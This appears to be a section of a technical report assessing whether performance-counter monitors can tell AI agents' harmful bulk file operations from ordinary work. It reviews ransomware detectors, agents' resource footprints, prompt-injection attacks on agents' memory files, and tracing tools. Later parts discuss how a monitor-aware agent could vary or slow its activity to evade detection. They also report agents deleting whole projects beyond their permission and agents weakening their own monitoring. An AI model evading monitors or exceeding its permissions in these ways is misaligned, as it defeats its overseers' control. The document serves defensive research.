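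A model trained with these features on NTFS, the usual Windows file system, had an F1 score of 98% on NTFS but only 74.4% on EXT4 and 70.39% on XFS, two Linux file systems. Harmless activity that was missing from the training data also caused false alarms. The false positive rate was 4.83% for a compression program, 39.44% for the MySQL database and 93.33% for the PostgreSQL database.

Reategui and colleagues then built their own detector with 82 features, including the size and location of disk requests. Nineteen of the features concern entropy, so the detector is not content-blind. With training on only one kind of system, it also did badly on others:

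| Trained on | Tested on | Harmless activity flagged | Ransomware activity missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTFS | EXT4 | 9.0% | 57.89% |
| NTFS | XFS | 14.12% | 60.26% |
| EXT4 | NTFS | 36.55% | 4.2% |
| Half-full XFS disk | XFS disk after simulated long use | 0.5% | 26.15% |
| EXT4 | Windows virtual machine stored on EXT4 | 43.63% | 20.57% |
| EXT4 | EXT4 with disk encryption | 59.11% | 29.79% |

The NTFS model's F1 scores were 55.73% on EXT4 and 51.65% on XFS, even lower than with the older features. It had relied mainly on the size of disk requests, which differs between Windows and Linux. A detector that relies on where data sits on the disk can also become less accurate on the machine where it was trained, because years of creating and deleting files scatter data across the disk.

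The EXT4 models' results are discouraging for a monitor that doesn't read file contents. These models relied heavily on entropy, and they missed little ransomware on the other two file systems, though they raised many false alarms. The features that transferred badly, request size and location, are ones that such a monitor could still use. Without entropy, it might therefore perform even worse on an unfamiliar system. Disk encryption is an exception, because it makes all written data look random, so entropy helps little there anyway.

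### What wider training repaired

Most of these failures became much smaller when Reategui and colleagues trained the detector on a wider range of systems. With all three file systems in the training data, the F1 score rose to 99.47% and the median false positive rate was 0.3%. Adding recordings from virtual machines and encrypted disks also improved results on those systems. The researchers then trained the detector mainly on emulated attacks, plus 1% of the recordings of real ransomware, and tested it on real ransomware. The detector missed a median of 0.9% of ransomware activity on NTFS and 1.95% on XFS.

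The detector still produced many false positives on databases that were not in its training data. After training on emulated ransomware, file conversion and compression, it flagged 46.47% of harmless PostgreSQL activity on EXT4 and 79.33% on XFS. Adding MySQL to the training data reduced false positives on other MySQL recordings to less than 1%, but it helped less with PostgreSQL, where the rates were still 30.89% on EXT4 and 55.21% on XFS.

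Removing the 12 least useful features reduced the XFS figure from 55% to below 20%. The researchers used PostgreSQL recordings to decide how many features to remove, so the improvement might be smaller for a database the designers had never seen.

These results support training a detector on the kinds of machine and harmless work it will encounter. A company with a few standard servers can do this more easily than a vendor whose product has to run everywhere. The company would still have to retrain the detector when it installs a new database or changes its file system.

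### Ransomware families left out of training

Wider training also has to cover different attacks. *Battle for Data Integrity*, a 2025 thesis from the University of Amsterdam, describes a test in which models were trained on five ransomware families and tested on a sixth. In ordinary cross-validation, with every family in the training data, the best model was XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, with an F1 score of 97.9%. The table gives the true positive rates on the omitted family for XGBoost and for a transformer, a neural network that uses the order of readings.

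| Family left out | XGBoost | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Darkside | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| LockBit | 94.6% | 95.9% |
| Conti | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| REvil | 74.2% | 97.7% |
| Ryuk | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| WannaCry | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average | 60.9% | 65.5% |

The models detected most new families well but hardly detected Ryuk and WannaCry, a difference the average obscures. The thesis suggests that this is because Ryuk attacks shared network folders and WannaCry copies itself to other computers, which produces different patterns from local file encryption. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The *RAPPER* detector did recognise WannaCry from processor events, although more slowly than other ransomware.

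The transformer did better on average because of a single family, REvil, so the ranking could easily change with other families. Still, the model with the best score in ordinary cross-validation was not the best at detecting new attacks. The test used only six ransomware families and six harmless programs, and it varied the attacks but not the machine. A detector installed elsewhere might face new attacks, hardware and harmless workloads together.

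### 2,160 false alarms a day

Even on a familiar machine, a low false positive rate can produce a great many false alarms. A monitor that makes one decision every 400 milliseconds, the response time that *Ransomware Detection in Healthcare* gives for the San Antonio detector, makes

86,400 / 0.4 = 216,000

decisions a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. If nothing harmful happens and the false positive rate is 1%, the monitor raises 2,160 false alarms. A company with 1,000 such computers would receive more than two million a day. The 1% is an assumption for the example, not a result from San Antonio.

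Real attacks would be hard to find among these alarms. Suppose there is a single one-minute attack each month, and the monitor flags all 150 of its windows. Over 30 days, the monitor also raises about 64,800 false alarms, so 99.8% of its alarms are false.

To average no more than one false alarm a day, the monitor would need a false positive rate below about 0.0005%. As a rule of thumb, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 648,000 independent harmless windows, or three full days of recordings, with no false alarms. The San Antonio group's main analyses each used 75,000 harmless windows.

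Designers can reduce false alarms by combining successive windows. If each harmless window has a probability *p* of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, the probability of *k* false flags in a row is

*p*ᵏ

With *p* = 0.01, the probability of two false alarms in a row is 1 in 10,000, and the probability of three in a row is 1 in a million. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the 216,000 daily decisions, assuming that errors are independent and that the detector flags 90% of harmful windows.

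| Windows that must be flagged | False alarms per day | Earliest alarm | Attacks detected within 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,160 | 0.4 seconds | Nearly 100% |
| Two in a row | About 22 | 0.8 seconds | 98.7% |
| Three in a row | About 0.2 | 1.2 seconds | 87.5% |
| Any three of the last five | About 2 | 1.2 seconds | 99.1% |

Waiting for three flagged windows in a row takes 0.8 seconds longer than acting on the first, enough time for an attacker to process another 160 files at 200 files per second. Alerting when any three of the last five windows are flagged produces more false alarms, but it can still catch an attack if the detector misses a harmful window.

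Longer windows delay detection. Reategui and colleagues calculate that their detector, with a five-second window, would recognise an attack within 5.2 seconds, and they note that combining windows would take longer. Requiring three such windows in a row would take about 15 seconds, enough time for an attacker to process 3,000 files at about 200 files a second.

False alarms are often not independent, because a harmless job can last for many windows. If a classifier mistakes a 20-minute backup for ransomware, it may flag 3,000 windows in a row, so requiring three or even 300 consecutive flags would not prevent the alarm. For PostgreSQL, with a false positive rate of 93.33%, three windows in a row would all be flagged about 81% of the time even if the errors were independent. Combining windows removes isolated errors, but a classifier that confuses a whole type of work with ransomware needs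 better training data or different evidence.

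## How an AI agent's ordinary work complicates detection

Ransomware researchers have compared attacks with a limited list of harmless activities, such as web browsing, file compression and running a database. An AI agent that writes software may install packages, compile a program, run tests and delete temporary folders within ten minutes, in an unplanned order. The Distinctness premise holds on such a machine only if harmful bulk operations are distinguishable from all of this work.

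### A coding agent's footprint

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the load that coding agents put on a computer. They ran Claude Code on 111 programming tasks using GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor, and repeated 33 of the tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet. Each run had its own container, an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel. The researchers sampled processor and memory use once a second but did not record disk activity, so their results can't show directly how closely a normal session resembles bulk encryption or deletion.

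The agent program used a steady 185 megabytes or so of memory. When the agent ran a demanding command, such as a test suite, memory use rose to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes for one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, which involved a library for medical images, memory use peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times the average of 264. Most tasks were less extreme, but the researchers cite a peak-to-average ratio of only two or three for ordinary cloud machines.

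Requiring several suspicious windows before raising an alarm may not filter out a two-second burst of ordinary work. If a detector makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, the burst fills five windows. A classifier that mistook it for ransomware could therefore flag three windows in a row and raise an alarm.

Agents also often repeat the same command. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. The *RAPPER* detector described earlier uses repetition as a sign of ransomware. Ransomware can process many files in the time an agent takes to run one test, so the two kinds of repetition may be easy to tell apart, but *RAPPER* does not test the detector on agents.

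A coding agent's normal behavior is hard to establish because it can vary between runs of the same task. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent wrote different code each time and took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Three runs are too few to show how much run times usually vary, but *AgentSpy* (2026), which tested monitoring tools on agents, offers some further evidence of variation. In 8 of 12 comparisons, the median run was faster with monitoring on. Monitoring cannot speed up an agent, so *AgentSpy* attributes these differences to variation between runs.

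On the same tasks, the agent used about 1.7 times as much processor time with Haiku as with GLM. A company that changes its agent's model may therefore have to retrain its detector, even if the computers and tasks stay the same.

The correlation between processor and memory use ranged from −0.84 in some tasks to +0.50 in others. This variation is a problem for methods such as Melaragno and Casey's, which rely on the ratios between usage figures, because those ratios may change whenever a coding agent runs a new command.

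### Question answering, web search and coding

Other agents use a computer differently. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that answered questions from a stored collection of documents, searched the web or wrote code. The language model ran remotely, and the researchers measured the containers running the agents' tools.

| Type of work | Average processor use | Average memory use | Largest share of time |
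|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 86% | Up to 98 GB | Searching the document collection |
| Web search | 14% | About 13 GB | Waiting for web services |
| Coding | 22% | 2 to 73 MB | Waiting for the language model |

The memory figures for coding are well below the 185 megabytes in *AgentCgroup*, probably because its containers also held the agent program. A detector trained on readings from one setup might therefore misclassify activity in the other, even when the same agent does the same work.

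Question answering was the most regular kind of work. Each search covered the same collection and returned a fixed number of passages, so peak processor use varied little between requests. Its standard deviation was 0.19 cores, compared with 1.57 for SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks based on real software projects. When an agent's normal readings vary less, smaller harmful changes are easier to detect. An agent that only looks up documents also has little reason to write gigabytes to a disk. Counters may therefore suit narrow agents better than coding agents, although Choi and colleagues did not test a detector.

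They did measure disk writes for BigCodeBench, a set of tasks in which the agent writes short programs to a specification. With a new request every two seconds, the disk wrote about 200 megabytes per second, close to its maximum of 207, or roughly 400 megabytes per request. Encrypting the 48,000 files from the accident described earlier, at 100 kilobytes each, would have written about 47 megabytes per second.

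Ransomware on this server could hardly have raised the total written, because the disk was already writing almost as fast as it could. It would mostly have slowed the agents down. Disk reads might still have revealed it, since encryption reads about as much as it writes, but the paper gives figures only for writes. The researchers identified the disk as the bottleneck in only one of the three coding benchmarks, BigCodeBench. A company would have to measure its own agents to know whether they write this much.

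### Harmless jobs that resemble attacks

In machine learning, a "hard negative" is a harmless example that is easy to mistake for a harmful one. A coding agent can produce several kinds of hard negative in one session. The table lists the load that four common jobs should cause, judging from what each job involves.

| Job | Expected load | Harmful operation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | Incoming network data, processor work to unpack it, many small writes | The writing stage of encryption |
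| Building software | Bursts of processor use, reads of many source files, writes of many new files | Encryption |
| Compressing an archive | Reads and processing of every byte, somewhat smaller writes | Encryption, or preparation for theft |
| Clearing a directory | Many changes to file records, little data written | Deletion |

Compression is particularly hard to distinguish from encryption. Suppose an agent compresses 10 gigabytes of text documents into a 3-gigabyte archive. The disk reads 10 gigabytes and writes 3, while encryption would write 10, so the ratio of writes to reads could distinguish the two. But photos and videos are usually compressed already, so an archive of 10 gigabytes of photos may take up nearly 10 gigabytes, and the ratio would be almost the same as for encryption. If the user also asked the agent to delete the originals afterwards, the job would look even more like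 ransomware.

Packages and builds complicate detection in another way, because the agent may not know what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues describe a build that includes a malicious package, which secretly reads the user's private login key and changes a settings file. The agent has only issued a normal build command, and the build may put a normal load on the computer. Stealing one key adds only a few kilobytes to that load, so a monitor that counts activity has almost nothing to detect.

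Harmless and harmful directory deletions can differ only in scope. Zhong and colleagues attribute 50 of their 290 reports partly to an agent that understood its task but went too far. One agent had permission to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In another case, a user switched off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. As with the 48,000 deleted files, a monitor would need some information about how much the user wanted deleted.

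Evidence from working computers suggests that agents also confuse detectors that have far more information than performance counters provide. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), by the security company Sophos, examined a week of the company's own data from Windows computers in June 2026 and found that coding agents set off rules written to catch human intruders. More than half of the blocked activity, measured by the number of computers affected, fell under rules about access to stored passwords and similar secrets. One agent was trying to download the official installer for the Python programming language. When the security software blocked its first method, the agent switched to another that intruders also use.

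Sophos considers much of this activity harmless, but some of it risky no matter who does it. The company does not report how many agents ran without setting off a rule, so its data do not give a false positive rate. It has already had to adjust a rule more than five years old because agents now also use the unusual way of writing commands that the rule detected.

The share of hard negatives in a test can change its result considerably. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that analyse records of agents' tool calls. One detector used only the names of the tools and general features of the session, such as its length and the size of the results. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be right. Changing only the share of hard negatives among the harmless sessions moved that figure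 between 3.9% and 11.7%.

The same study trained several detectors on one set of agent sessions and tested them on another. None did better than chance on the second set, even though one was nearly perfect when trained and tested on that set alone. These detectors use tool records rather than performance counters, but the results suggest that a detector's performance on one collection of agent tasks may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

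### No direct test of counters on agents

Nobody appears to have published a test of a counter-based ransomware detector on the ordinary work of AI agents. The harmless workloads in the ransomware studies include some jobs that agents do, such as compression and software installation, but not an agent's mixture of them. Gan and colleagues did test ClawGuard on agents, but it uses radio emissions instead of counters.

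A few researchers have recorded counters during attacks that a language model helped carry out. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that caused little processor-counter or disk activity in a test environment. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) reports similar recordings of an attack that found 288 files and selected ten for encryption, which is barely a bulk operation. Neither paper uses its recordings to measure how often a detector would confuse such an attack with an agent's normal work.

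### Attacks on an agent's memory and settings

The most detailed test of detectors on agents' normal activity concerns a different kind of harm, the corruption of files that many agents keep for themselves, including notes from earlier sessions, instructions about how to behave, and settings. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, call these files the agent's self-state. An attacker who misleads an agent, for example through a document it reads, may get it to corrupt these files using its legitimate permissions.

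The researchers ran a simple agent on coding, research questions, system operations and general assistance. They used 176 normal runs to train the detectors that needed training, and another 60 to measure false alarms. In 32 of those 60, the agent changed its own stored files as part of its work. In 35 of the 55 attacks, the agent acted on malicious content. In the other 20, the researchers used the agent's account to delete files or change permissions directly, to simulate an agent that an attacker already controlled.

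They compared nine detectors:

| Detector | Evidence and method | Attacks flagged, of those it could judge | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE | Changes between snapshots of the stored files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Rules about system calls that change the stored files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Graphs of how programs and files affected each other | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
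| Size and timing, all work together | Unusual size or timing of a change | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Size and timing, by type of work | The same, compared with similar work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted combination of size, timing and related features | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART | One decision tree using the same features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS | A sum of small decision trees using the same features | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

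STIDE flagged every attack, but this is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from normal work, because a program that flagged every run would have done the same. STIDE also flagged 26 of the 28 normal runs in which the agent had not changed its stored files, so it was mostly reacting to unfamiliar but harmless system calls.

The false alarms from AIDE and Falco were more understandable. Among normal runs, the tools flagged only those in which the agent had changed its own files, and AIDE flagged all 32 of those. AIDE detected file changes reliably, but an agent has to update its memory to do its job. The researchers wrote the AIDE and Falco rules specifically for these files, so the results do not describe either tool's standard settings.

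CART and FIGS were the most selective, but they could classify only the 23 attacks that involved an identifiable write of known size. Of all 55 attacks, CART detected 15 (27%) and FIGS detected 13 (24%). Their false positive rate was only 5% partly because 28 of the 60 normal runs had no write to classify. They flagged 3 of the 32 normal runs that had a write, or about 9%. All these rates are uncertain because the 60 normal runs came from only 20 scenarios, each repeated three times.

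The two size-and-timing detectors are the closest to a monitor that counts activity. They score each change by how far its size, or the time since the last similar change, departs from normal:

score = max( |*s* − μₛ| / σₛ , |*q* − μ_q| / σ_q )

where *s* is the change in file size, *q* is the logarithm of the time since the previous change, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in normal runs. A score of 2 or more counts as suspicious. Suppose an agent's updates to its memory file normally add 300 bytes, with a standard deviation of 100, and the timing is ordinary. A malicious note of 320 bytes scores 0.2 and passes. One of 5,000 bytes scores 47.

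Comparing each run with runs of similar work reduced false alarms from 10 to 7 and caught one more attack. This is weak evidence that knowing the agent's type of work helps, because a few runs account for the whole difference.

Chen and colleagues explain the general difficulty with a condition much like the one that prevents a monitor from telling a theft from a backup. Let *a* be an operation that an attacker caused, ℓ a legitimate one, and π(*x*) everything a detector receives about operation *x*. If

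π(*a*) = π(ℓ)

then the detector has to give both operations the same result. This is true only of a detector's particular inputs. Another detector that also received the agent's instructions, for example, might be able to separate the two operations.

### Small changes and bulk operations

These detectors had much more detailed evidence than performance counters provide. Several could identify the file that changed, and UNICORN had a record of the programs involved. Even so, counters may do as well or better at some tasks.

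The harmful changes were often tiny, however. Some replaced a whole file, but others changed a single line or no more than four bytes, enough to switch a setting from "false" to "true". It would be unreasonable to expect a monitor to find a four-byte change in a disk's write total. Encrypting 10 gigabytes of documents writes billions of bytes, and that volume alone could distinguish it from an agent only updating its notes.

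The results for normal runs do not carry over to bulk operations either. For the coding tasks, the researchers chose small programming exercises that would produce different patterns of memory updates, not heavy disk use. A counter-based detector might flag hardly any of these 60 runs and still raise an alarm whenever an agent installed a large set of packages.

The study does support the more limited conclusion that better records of an operation may not distinguish an attack from legitimate work that includes the same kind of operation. Detecting malicious bulk operations therefore depends heavily on the agent's normal workload. A monitor has a much better chance of detecting an attack by an agent that never handles more than a few megabytes than by one that compresses archives and clears build folders every day.

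### Tracing activity to a tool call

Separating the readings by tool call can make them more useful. A total for the whole machine may combine a test suite, a package installation and another user's backup. A separate figure for each call can reveal that a command for listing files has written several gigabytes.

Zheng and colleagues built a system that does this for memory. It uses control groups, a Linux feature that manages and measures the resources of a set of processes together. Whenever the agent runs a shell command, a small program puts the command in its own temporary group, records its peak memory use and running time, and removes the group when the command ends. The agent software needs no changes. The researchers wanted to share memory fairly between agents, so the prototype does not detect attacks or record disk use.

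The agent can also declare in advance whether a command will need a lot of memory, and a monitor can compare that declaration with the readings. But the declaration comes from the agent, so it is most useful when the agent has made an honest mistake about what the command will do.

Zhong and colleagues tested a more informative version of the same idea, a file system called YoloFS that shows the agent which files each command has changed and lets it undo the changes. They gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but YoloFS still held them back until the user had reviewed them. These results are encouraging for accidental damage, but the method needs a list of changed files, which performance counters cannot supply.

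### Linking activity to the agent's instructions

A tool call shows which command caused the activity but not why the agent ran it. AgentSight, mentioned earlier as a system that combines an agent's messages with records of its actions, tries to fill this gap. It was an earlier project by some of the same researchers, and Zheng and colleagues describe three ways in which it links a model's reply to later system events:

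- It follows the processes that the agent starts, and the processes that those start in turn.
- It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply.
- It checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the reply also appear in the system calls.

In one test of AgentSight, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a program. A web page with hidden instructions then led the agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37 and passed them to a second language model, which flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. This was one of three case studies, and the researchers do not report how often AgentSight flags harmless sessions.

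AgentSight can lose the connection between an exchange with the language model and its effect if the effect comes later. For example, an agent might schedule a job that another program runs an hour after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to each exchange. The label passes to the processes that the exchange starts, the files they write, and any process that later opens those files. When the scheduled job runs, its label still identifies the exchange that created it.

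AgentLoupe traced a delayed attack of this kind in one test. In another, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a stored file, and a separate session later read the file and obeyed it. The label connected the two sessions. This second case is a self-state attack, the type that Chen and colleagues studied. They could identify the changed file and tell that the agent had changed it in all 21 attacks they examined this way. They could do the same in all 21 matching harmless runs, so this information did not show whether a change was malicious. AgentLoupe also provides the request that led to the change, which a person or another model can then judge.

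Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels are wrong. The method could connect an agent to activity it did not cause if labels spread too easily, or miss real connections if they spread too little. Their two cases show that the method can work, but not how reliable it would be on a busy computer.

Even detailed records may not show whether an agent's activity is harmful. The security company Elastic (2026) examined a July 2026 case in which a coding agent on a Mac made a local application reachable from the internet and arranged for it to stay reachable. Elastic had process, file and network records and knew that the activity came from the agent, but it could not tell whether the user was managing their own application remotely or something more serious had happened. It recommends keeping such alerts and recording both explanations.

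### What the extra context costs

AgentSight slowed three test workloads by an average of 2.9%, and AgentLoupe slowed similar ones by 4.5% to 8%. These slowdowns are modest, and the larger drawbacks concern privacy and independence.

The decrypted traffic that both systems read can include the user's requests, passages from private documents and the model's replies. If the language model that analyses the records runs on another company's servers, this material leaves the organisation. A hospital that chose performance counters to avoid reading patient data would lose that benefit.

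Monitoring traffic can compromise privacy even when the traffic stays encrypted. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reviews research on what observers can learn from the size and timing of encrypted messages. One method identified which agent had produced the traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. Another used the lengths of the pieces in which an AI assistant's text arrived to reconstruct 27% of its responses and infer the topic of 53%. A running total of bytes sent reveals much less, because it does not preserve the size of each message.

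Recording resource use for each tool call is less intrusive than reading messages. A monitor could keep the figures without the text of the command, but it would need the text to detect that a file-listing command had written several gigabytes. Keeping the text is more intrusive because commands often include file names and sometimes passwords.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe lose some independence from the agent because they collect their evidence through the watched computer's kernel and the encryption library that the agent uses. An agent with administrator rights might be able to interfere with this evidence. The second language model could also be misled, since it reads text that an attacker may have written.

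A monitor in the hypervisor is harder to tamper with than one inside the virtual machine, but the agent's messages are usually encrypted before they reach it. It would generally need information from software inside the virtual machine to link its counts to a particular request.

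## When the agent can vary its footprint

The Persistence premise requires harmful bulk operations to stand out no matter how the agent performs them. Recordings of known ransomware can't establish this, because they contain only the methods those programs used. An agent can write a new script for each attempt, and some agents can already predict how much memory a command will need.

### When two operations give the same readings

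The overlap condition that Chen and colleagues stated for attacks on an agent's stored files applies equally to bulk operations. If the monitor's input π is the same for a harmful operation *a* and a legitimate operation ℓ, so that

π(*a*) = π(ℓ)

then the monitor has to flag both or pass both, whether its rule is a simple threshold or a neural network. Making the rule stricter replaces a missed attack with a false alarm.

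Counter readings vary from run to run, so two operations will rarely produce identical figures. In practice, detection depends on how often harmful and legitimate work produce the same reading. In the invented example below, a monitor receives one of three readings for each of 1,000 intervals, half of which are harmful.

| Reading | Harmful intervals | Legitimate intervals | Best label | Errors |
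|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 350 | Legitimate | 50 |
| Medium | 150 | 100 | Harmful | 100 |
| High | 300 | 50 | Harmful | 50 |

The best rule gives each reading the label that is right more often, and it still makes 200 errors, or 20%. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. If *w* is the share of harmful intervals, and P(*x*) and Q(*x*) are the probabilities of reading *x* during harmful and legitimate work, the minimum is

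*e*\* = Σ min[*w*P(*x*), (1 − *w*)Q(*x*)]

More training data helps a classifier learn the best label for each reading, but even with a million intervals in the same proportions, it would still be wrong 20% of the time. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) explains that a suitable classifier's error rate approaches the Bayes error as its training data grows, and that the Bayes error is zero only if the classes are completely separable.

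Processing the readings differently doesn't help either. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that processing data can never lower the Bayes error, because it can lose information but not add any. For example, reducing 200 readings to a mean and a standard deviation may make a classifier easier to train, but the best possible classifier using those two figures cannot beat the best one using the original readings.

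Many of the failures described earlier had a different cause. When the IBM and EPFL researchers added more file systems to their training data, their detector improved greatly, so the readings must have contained useful differences that the original detector had not learned. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) notes that it can be very hard to tell when the problem is the data rather than the classifier. Statistical methods can estimate the Bayes error from recordings even when the underlying probabilities are unknown. Such an estimate could help a company decide whether it needs a better classifier or different evidence, but only for the kinds of activity in the recordings, because P changes if an agent changes how it works.

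### Why bulk operations need not overlap

Chen and colleagues apply the overlap condition only to attacks that match at least one legitimate update to the same file. They explicitly do not claim that all attacks do.

Whether a bulk operation produces readings similar to those of legitimate work depends on what legitimate work the machine does. Encrypting a 10-gigabyte archive could closely match the usual load on a server that compresses archives of that size every night, but it might match nothing on a machine whose agent only looks up documents.

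Chen and colleagues define the input as information about a single operation and note that later behaviour may add evidence. Two operations that look alike in one interval may therefore look different over a whole task.

Persistence still demands more than one clear difference. ClawGuard's developers count two activities as separable if the distance between their readings exceeds drift and noise. Extending their formula to an agent with a choice of methods gives

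min d(P_m, Q) > d_drift + d_noise

where *m* ranges over all the methods that are open to the agent and still serve its purpose, P_m is the distribution of readings for method *m*, and Q is the distribution for legitimate work. The minimum matters because one overlapping method is enough to make the premise false. If the agent's purpose requires it to process a large amount of data, it may have few methods to choose from. Nobody appears to have measured this minimum for AI agents and performance counters, so the premise remains unproven.

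### Three kinds of agent

How much this matters depends on why the agent causes harm. An agent that makes a mistake, such as the one that deleted 48,000 files, has no reason to choose a method that is hard to detect, although its mistake may happen to look like normal work.

Another agent may pursue harm without regard to the monitor. JadePuffer, which encrypted and deleted database records, seems to have done this. It explained its reasoning in plain-language code comments, and the published accounts mention no attempt to adjust its use of the computer. The harmful purpose came from a person, however, while the agent handled the technical work. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) reports Sysdig's clarification that a person set up and directed the operation, supplied its servers and chose the victim. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack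 solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) had described an attack with no human at the keyboard.

An agent that takes the monitor into account is the hardest case, because it may choose its method partly by what the monitor can detect. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. That monitoring did not involve performance counters. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. If they were overzealous, they belong with the agents that err, even though they considered the monitoring before weakening it.

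An agent that can evade a monitor may not be inclined to. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, but the evidence came largely from tests in which the company had told the models to do so. In OpenAI's wider evaluations, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The evasion tests are also weak evidence about performance counters, because controlling a computer's disk and processor load is a different task from controlling what one writes.

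The ransomware results apply mainly to agents that intend harm and ignore the monitor, especially those that run a dedicated encryption program. They also apply to an agent that encrypts files by mistake, but many reported accidents involve deletion, which the ransomware studies hardly tested.

We can learn little from tests on ransomware about an agent that takes the monitor into account. Some ransomware includes features meant to avoid detection, and Aboelmagd's group altered its samples to make them harder to detect. But the criminals or researchers chose those features before the test, and the programs did not choose new methods in response to the detector.

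A program's normal activity can obscure an attack. When Zhou and colleagues placed ransomware inside the text editor Notepad++, five of their six classifiers scored 0% precision and the other about 51%. They attribute this to the classifiers learning to tolerate variation in the readings, so that the editor's own activity masked the changes caused by the ransomware. The test covered only one modified program and used classifiers trained to detect malware in general, so it doesn't show how often a detector built for bulk encryption would miss such an attack.

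### Slower operations and other safeguards

An agent may have to work more slowly to be less conspicuous. *GuardFS* (2024) provides some evidence from a test of a Linux file system that detects ransomware and limits its damage. The test ran on a small single-board computer that was also handling file transfers. Roar, a program that encrypts more slowly to seem less aggressive, evaded detection better than the two other programs tested, but it did less damage before the detector caught it.

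| Ransomware | Files encrypted before detection | Data encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Roar | 3 | 2.1 KB |
| RansomwarePoC | 18 | 12.3 KB |
| DarkRadiation | 35 | 23.9 KB |

The files averaged only about 700 bytes, so the test is a poor guide to losses of ordinary documents. A monitor in the file system also has more information than one that reads performance counters.

If an agent works at half the rate but takes twice as long to detect, it encrypts, deletes or steals the same amount of data. The extra time reduces the loss only if another safeguard, such as a user who finds an unreadable document, can stop the operation before the detector does.

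Attackers may also prefer to be fast. *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem* (2021) compares aggressive and stealthy malware in a model of attacks on connected devices. Defenders detected aggressive ransomware most often, yet it gave attackers the most value relative to their expectations. A fast attack may be easier to detect but leaves defenders less time to respond. The comparison assumes that attackers weigh risk against reward, which may not be true of an AI agent with another goal.

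Later safeguards can also act too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that the company's monitoring may identify a problem only after an action is complete, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. It advises that the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes.

### Combining independent signals

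A second signal may separate operations that look alike to the first. If π₁ is the input from performance counters and π₂ comes from another source, a monitor that uses both cannot distinguish *a* from ℓ only if

π₁(*a*) = π₁(ℓ) and π₂(*a*) = π₂(ℓ)

The data-processing theorem supports this approach. Ignoring one of two signals is a form of processing, so the best possible rule using both signals is at least as good as the best rule using either alone. An actual classifier may still get worse with more inputs, and Aboelmagd's detector did get slightly worse when it used counters as well as processor traces.

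The contents of modified files could provide a second signal. The detector in *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) looks for signs of encryption in these files and reached about 97% accuracy in its best configuration. The signs remain in the file however the program ran the encryption. The paper recommends runtime monitors to stop damage quickly and content analysis to find encryption the monitors missed, including in backups.

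But this second detector reads file contents, and a company may have chosen performance counters to avoid that. It also detects only encryption, not deletion or theft.

Raising an alarm when either the counters or the content check detects an attack catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases. Suppose the counters miss 20% of attacks and the content check misses 10%, with false positive rates of 1% and 2%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%, of attacks, but at least one flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%, of harmless cases. An agent that takes both signals into account could make their misses coincide more often, raising the combined miss rate above 2%.

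If the counters suggest ransomware but the trace does not confirm it, the alarm could be false or the ransomware could be disguised. Aboelmagd and colleagues' detector restores the affected files from backups as a precaution. This could protect a computer running an unfamiliar program, but it could repeatedly discard useful work on a computer where an agent is legitimately rewriting a project.

### Restricting access in advance

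A company can also prevent some operations without recognising them. If an agent only needs to read an archive, the company can withhold permission to change or delete it. The company then doesn't need a monitor to distinguish harmful encryption of the archive from legitimate encryption, because the agent can't encrypt it. Read access may still be enough for theft, unless the company also limits where the agent can send data.

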